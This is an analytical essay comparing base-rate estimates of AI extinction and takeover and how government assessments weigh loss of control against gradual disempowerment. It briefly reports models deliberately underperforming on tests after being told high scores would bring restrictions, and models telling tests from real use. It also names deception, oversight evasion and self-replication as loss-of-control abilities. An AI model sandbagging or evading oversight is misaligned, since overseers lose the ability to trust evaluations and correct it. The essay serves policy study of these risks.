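The choice of reference class can change an estimate more than any fact about AI. After humans arrived, 50% of large animal species died out, which gives a base rate of 50% if humans are the only comparable newcomer. Other apes are also intelligent, and none of the other seven living great ape species is known to have wiped out another species. Dividing 50% by all eight great ape species gives an average of 6.25%, and dividing it by the roughly 450 primate species gives 0.11%. Humans also use about half of the land, so the same calculations give the same three figures for control of resources.

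The table shows the result of replacing Freitas-Groff's average for the species class with each of these figures, giving every class equal weight and omitting his adjustment for AI's speed.

| Animal cases | Figure for the species class | Average for extinction | Average for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans as the only newcomer | 50% | 11.3% | 28.5% |
| Average great ape | 6.25% | 2.5% | 17.6% |
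| Average primate | 0.11% | 1.3% | 16.1% |
| Left out | – | 1.6% | 21.4% |

The estimate for extinction varies almost ninefold, from 1.3% to 11.3%, while the estimate for control varies by less than a factor of two. A forecaster who expects AI to wipe people out is therefore relying heavily on the comparison with humans and mammoths. Expecting AI to run a large part of the economy doesn't require a comparison with animals, but that outcome is also much less alarming.

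Freitas-Groff considers humans the most useful comparison, because no other species so obviously has general intelligence. Dividing by 450 would treat lemurs and humans as equally good models of superhuman AI. He also notes that humans, the exception, are the most intelligent species, which may mean that something even more intelligent would be more dangerous.

The unit of counting matters too. In the data he used, about one in nine major AI companies had an incident that killed many people or seriously disrupted a country, or nearly did. If nine companies each run that risk independently, the chance of at least one such incident is

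1 − (8/9)⁹ ≈ 65%.

His extinction estimate was ten to a hundred times as high when he treated every company, patent or publication as a separate source of risk as when he treated superhuman AI as a single invention. This is one way a crowded race could be more dangerous than a single project. But companies copy one another's methods and share the same faults, so their risks are not independent and the true increase should be smaller.

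A forecaster could count past disasters instead of drawing analogies with AI. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds that since 1500, catastrophes with a 10% death rate have occurred about once in 500 years. That implies roughly a 10% chance of one in the next 50 years. The method works for sudden mass death from any cause but would miss gradual disempowerment.

### Objections and replies

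Critics of this kind of forecasting usually complain that it turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps citing the cases that suit it. Freitas-Groff accepts that there are many possible reference classes, but replies that some are more plausible than others and that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone needs to reach a very high or very low figure.

That reply works less well for collections of frightening precedents. Writers who warn about AI often cite Cortés, along with hired soldiers who turned on their employers, such as Rome's Praetorian Guard, the Ottoman Janissaries and Russia's Wagner Group. These cases show that a stronger or better-placed force can take control, but not how often it does, because nobody has counted the hired armies that stayed loyal or the invasions that failed. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army in 1896, and Japan avoided colonisation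 by adopting Western industry and weapons. Some of the cited forces also failed to take or keep control. Wagner's 2023 mutiny ended in about a day, and the sultan destroyed the Janissaries in 1826.

There are also far fewer independent cases than there seem to be. European conquests from the sixteenth century onwards shared the same ships, guns and diseases, so ten of them are not ten independent trials. Of the 17 figures in Freitas-Groff's table of extinctions caused by new species, 14 are about the effects of one species, humans. He gives overlapping figures less weight, but that doesn't add independent cases. With so few, moving one from "catastrophe" to "survival" can change the rate a great deal.

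One reader thought that using historical base rates could create a false sense of security, because superhuman AI might threaten all carbon-based life, which nothing in the past has done. Freitas-Groff replies that the main arguments for AI risk are about intelligence in general. If any intelligent agent tends to seize resources, then intelligent animals should have done so too, and their record is a fair test. This reply supports using history to test the argument for misaligned takeover. It is less relevant to gradual disempowerment, because that argument relies on claims about wages, taxes and competition, which have to be tested against human societies.

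The most important objection is that people will build and own AI, whereas mammoths did not design humans and horses did not own the tractors that replaced them. Freitas-Groff agrees that this could make his species figures too high. Owners have lost control before, though. The sultans of Egypt bought their Mamluk soldiers as slaves and trained them from boyhood, and in 1250 the Mamluks took the throne. But the Mamluks had ambitions of their own, so they are a precedent for misaligned AI.

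The tractor and the power loom are better comparisons for AI that does what its owner wants. Owners lost nothing to these machines, which ruined people who had only their labor to sell. This record makes Davidson's forecast that power will end up with a few owners look more likely than everyone losing it. It is weakest as evidence on Kulveit and colleagues' main concern, though, because these machines never made decisions such as what a farm should grow.

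## How official risk assessments weigh systemic risk against loss of control

In most of their published assessments, governments take loss of control more seriously as a possible catastrophe than the effects of competition or of replacing people with AI. They define loss of control, describe tests for it and in some cases attach legal duties to it, while treating the other effects mainly as social or economic problems. They rarely put a probability on either danger, and history provides no firm base rate for either. In these documents, "loss of control" means AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. That is close to a misaligned takeover, though it also covers cases where someone deliberately tells an AI to escape control.

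### Two official meanings of "systemic risk"

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and classes loss of control as a malfunction. It defines systemic risks as those that result from widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy. It discusses two: effects on jobs and effects on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make their own decisions and act on them.

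The European Union (EU) uses the term "systemic risk" much more widely than Bengio and colleagues do. Under its AI Act, systemic risks are large-scale harms that could come from the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how the companies that make these models can comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four systemic risks that these companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Bengio and colleagues count disruption of the labour market as a systemic risk but not loss of control, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the EU's usage differs on loss of control.

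Suppose an official assigns a 6% probability to a catastrophic loss of control, 3% to a catastrophic attack with a biological weapon and 2% to a catastrophe through lost jobs and autonomy, with no overlap. Systemic risk in Bengio and colleagues' sense is then 2%. In the EU's sense it includes the first two risks, so it is at least 9%, and 11% if the official also attributes the third to AI models. The official could therefore truthfully call systemic risk either larger or smaller than loss of control, depending on the definition.

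Neither meaning of "systemic risk" matches structural catastrophe. The EU counts a lone terrorist who gets help from a model as a systemic risk. Bengio and colleagues include people thinking less critically because they rely on chatbots, but they treat races between companies or countries as an obstacle to managing risk rather than as a systemic risk.

### What each assessment covers

The UK government assesses long-term risks separately from emergencies. Its *National Risk Register* (2025) scores possible emergencies by likelihood and impact, while its *Chronic Risks Analysis* (July 2025) covers 26 long-term problems, including AI. The AI entry discusses bias, fraud, cyberattacks, job losses, a shrinking tax base and a possible arms race, but no scenario in which AI escapes human control. In February 2026, the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next register would include such a scenario.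 The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government keeps all the risks under review and that the register already refers to AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

A 2022 US law required an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) prepared it at the research organisation RAND. They cover six hazards, including AI and asteroid impacts. They discuss AI partly as a possible contributor to nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage. They also list two further dangers: disruption of social, economic and governance systems, and "global human disempowerment".

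China's most influential AI standards body released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern about loss of control in the framework. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said the framework's aims include humanity's long-term survival. The framework also covers slower changes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes warnings that AI could unsettle the "traditional social order" by changing views on employment, fertility and education, and that reliance on AI could weaken people's ability to learn and create.

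The Chinese text also uses "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, so counting how often the phrase appears could overstate how much of the framework is about AI that resists its operators.

| Assessment | Loss of control | Gradual or competitive harms | Probability or ranking | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Yes, as a malfunction | Jobs and autonomy; competition as an obstacle to safety | None for either route | Evidence for policymakers, without recommendations |
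| EU Code of Practice | Yes, one of four risks companies must always assess | Only through wider duties, such as those on harm to democracy | Each company judges likelihood and severity for its own model | Companies must reduce the risk until it is acceptable |
| UK register and chronic risks analysis | No scenario | Jobs, inequality, an arms race, dominant technology companies | Scores for emergencies but not for chronic risks | Planning by government, businesses and charities |
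| RAND assessment for the US government | Lists "global human disempowerment" | Lists disruption of social, economic and governance systems | Discusses uncertainty and timing separately | Informs federal planning for catastrophes |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Yes | Employment, social order, dependence on AI | No probabilities | Technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life |

### Gradual disempowerment as a catastrophe or a social harm

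The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguished two kinds of loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In the passive kind, people let AI systems make important decisions that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. The passive kind is close to gradual disempowerment, and the report treated it as a form of loss of control.

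In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues limit their discussion of loss of control to the active kind. In a footnote, they refer readers interested in the passive kind to the section on human autonomy, which is mostly about individuals. In one study cited there, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. Bengio and colleagues also consider whether such losses could add up across economic, political and social systems until they crossed a threshold, which is Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. They call this highly speculative and note that researchers have no empirical methods for detecting or measuring it.

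The earlier edition treated gradual disempowerment as a kind of loss of control, but the 2026 edition treats it as a speculative extension of a social harm. It is also narrower overall, concentrating on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The narrower scope doesn't fully explain the change, because the 2026 edition still covers effects on jobs.

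The writing group knew the argument. Its members included Kasirzadeh, as well as Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. Tom Davidson and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that gradual disempowerment is a large separate danger, were also members. With such different views, the group may have found it easier to agree on the evidence about clinicians than on the risk to humanity as a whole.

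The EU's definition of loss of control excludes most gradual disempowerment. The definition, quoted in full in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down "a model", for example because the model is deceptive or seeks power. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, a company could still shut down any of its models, but it would fall behind its competitors if it did.

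According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the Code also has wider categories that require companies to look for risks to fundamental rights and society, including harm to democratic processes. A company could use these categories to study whether its model was weakening voters' influence, but it would struggle to separate its own model's effect from the whole industry's.

In the British analysis, the passage closest to gradual disempowerment is in the entry on large technology companies, not the one on AI. The UK Government says a few dominant companies could threaten to leave unless governments cut taxes and regulation, which might weaken governments' control. This would be a structural loss of influence to companies, but the analysis does not describe it as permanent.

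Of these assessments, RAND's comes closest to treating lost influence as a catastrophe in itself, because it lists human disempowerment among the global catastrophic risks. But disempowerment could happen gradually or through a takeover, and Chin lists these two routes separately.

### Why governments avoid probabilities

One reason official assessments don't give a probability for loss of control is that experts disagree too much. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider it implausible, while others consider it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it would be. If half of a panel answered 0.1% and the other half 20%, the average would be about 10%, and a government that published it would have to defend a figure that nobody on the panel believed.

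The British authorities give a more specific reason for not estimating the likelihood of the slow route. They estimate likelihoods for emergencies but consider this approach less effective for chronic risks, which are systemic and last a long time. They use workshops and scenarios for those instead. Gradual disempowerment is hard to split into premises for much the same reason.

Scenarios let officials plan without agreeing on how likely each one is. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), they range from slower progress with less disruption than expected to very fast progress with widespread job losses and severe risks. A finance ministry could use the fast-progress scenario to check whether its tax system would still raise enough money, but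 to decide how much to spend now, it would also need to know whether the scenario's probability is closer to 1% or 30%.

Official assessments can also limit uncertainty by looking only a short way ahead. The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* covers only the period to 2025 because AI was changing quickly and there was no agreed way to measure it. The short horizon allows better evidence but excludes almost all of the risk from competition and gradual disempowerment, which would develop slowly.

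Cautious wording can also fit a very wide range of estimates. In 2023, UK Government scientists wrote that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, though many experts thought it highly unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 30% can both agree that the evidence doesn't rule it out.

Official bodies could publish estimates. Bengio and colleagues worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities, and the institute has asked its own panels about catastrophe. An unofficial Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues had experts rate misalignment and competition on the same scale. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss of control. If Congress passed it, the United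 States might eventually have an official estimate for loss of control but still none for gradual disempowerment.

### Tests for models and monitoring for society

Loss of control is easier to regulate because much of it depends on what a particular model can do. Bengio and colleagues list seven relevant abilities, including deception, evading oversight and self-replication. Developers can test a model for each before releasing it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two models on the steps needed for self-replication, and the models did well at obtaining computing power but less consistently at the other steps. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Many of these frameworks commit the company to adding safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability.

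These tests are less reliable than they sound because models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, and some have deliberately scored badly in experiments after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. No one has established how capable a model must be before the risk of it undermining control justifies mandatory safeguards, so the thresholds in company frameworks are partly guesses.

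Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments track how quickly companies adopt AI and what happens to employment, wages and the skills employers want. Two national studies, from the United States and Denmark, found no effect on overall employment, but others found fewer jobs for early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. There is no agreed figure at which a government would have to act, and no one can stop a decline in hiring the way a company can hold back a model that fails a safety test. Bengio and colleagues consider acceptable levels of risk especially hard to set for harms that affect society widely.

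Legal duties also cover loss of control more directly than gradual disempowerment. California's SB 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must identify and report, but gradual disempowerment might never produce an incident to report. The safety chapter of the EU Code applies to providers of the most advanced models, not to providers of AI systems, so it doesn't cover the many employers and ministries whose separate decisions would cause gradual disempowerment. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts of the Code also included violations of fundamental rights among the identified systemic risks, but the final list has only four.

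Assessing one model at a time can also understate the combined risk from many models. If ten companies each release a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost 10%. A government might well consider that unacceptable even if each company considers its own 1% acceptable.

Rules about loss of control can still reduce one structural cause of catastrophe, the competitive pressure to release models quickly. If the law requires every company to run the same tests, a careful company loses less to its rivals by delaying a release. But the rules don't reduce the pressure to replace staff with models that have passed every test.

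### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

In late 2026 the British government began to stress loss of control much more than its published risk assessments do. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that humans must always keep control over AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He warned that the world was approaching a point where AI could improve itself without human direction.

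The AI Security Institute had written to Burnham the day before. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute's leaders as saying that no known method ensures a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. In February, Bengio and colleagues had still judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. The two statements are compatible, but the institute's is much less reassuring about future systems.

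Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

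The institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law.

The compact is only a proposal, but in its current form it would widen the gap between the two routes. The AI systems in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario could satisfy the first three guardrails while people lost their jobs and political influence. The fourth is broad enough to cover those losses, but the government's examples for it are science, medicine and bad actors. Burnham also said that elected governments should shape AI's future, but none of the guardrails would show whether governments were losing the power to do so.

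Even so, the warning is partly about a structural process, in which AI companies are handing their own research to AI and competition gives each of them a reason to do it quickly. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. If people lose control of AI this way, they will first have handed over much of the work of building it, for the same commercial reasons that drive gradual disempowerment.

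### Whether the emphasis follows the danger

Governments have good reasons to concentrate on what they can test. Officials have limited money and staff, and may do better to spend them on a cheap test that prevents a 1% risk than on a vague programme against a 10% risk. Laws also have to apply to specific people or organisations. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. Early action against gradual disempowerment would be especially likely to go wrong, because nobody knows which measures would preserve human influence.

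But this argument is about where effort is useful, not which catastrophe is more likely. When Bengio and colleagues call large-scale effects on autonomy highly speculative, they are describing the evidence rather than estimating a low probability. Their task was to summarise existing research, so subjects that researchers neglect get little space in their assessment. The 2025 edition said that active, unintended loss of control had received the most attention from researchers.

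Some people inside these institutions share the critics' concern. At a RAND event, RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux compared AI to climate change, describing it as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe" in which harms gradually worsen and weaken people's institutions and agency. If institutions wait for better evidence before acting, such harms could become irreversible.

Structural harms may also be easier to test for than current practice suggests. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its employees depend too heavily on AI. A government could run a drill on a whole ministry by switching off its AI for a week to see whether staff could still pay pensions on time. It could also set a minimum standard in advance, much as companies already set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and require the ministry to retrain or rehire people if it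 fell short.
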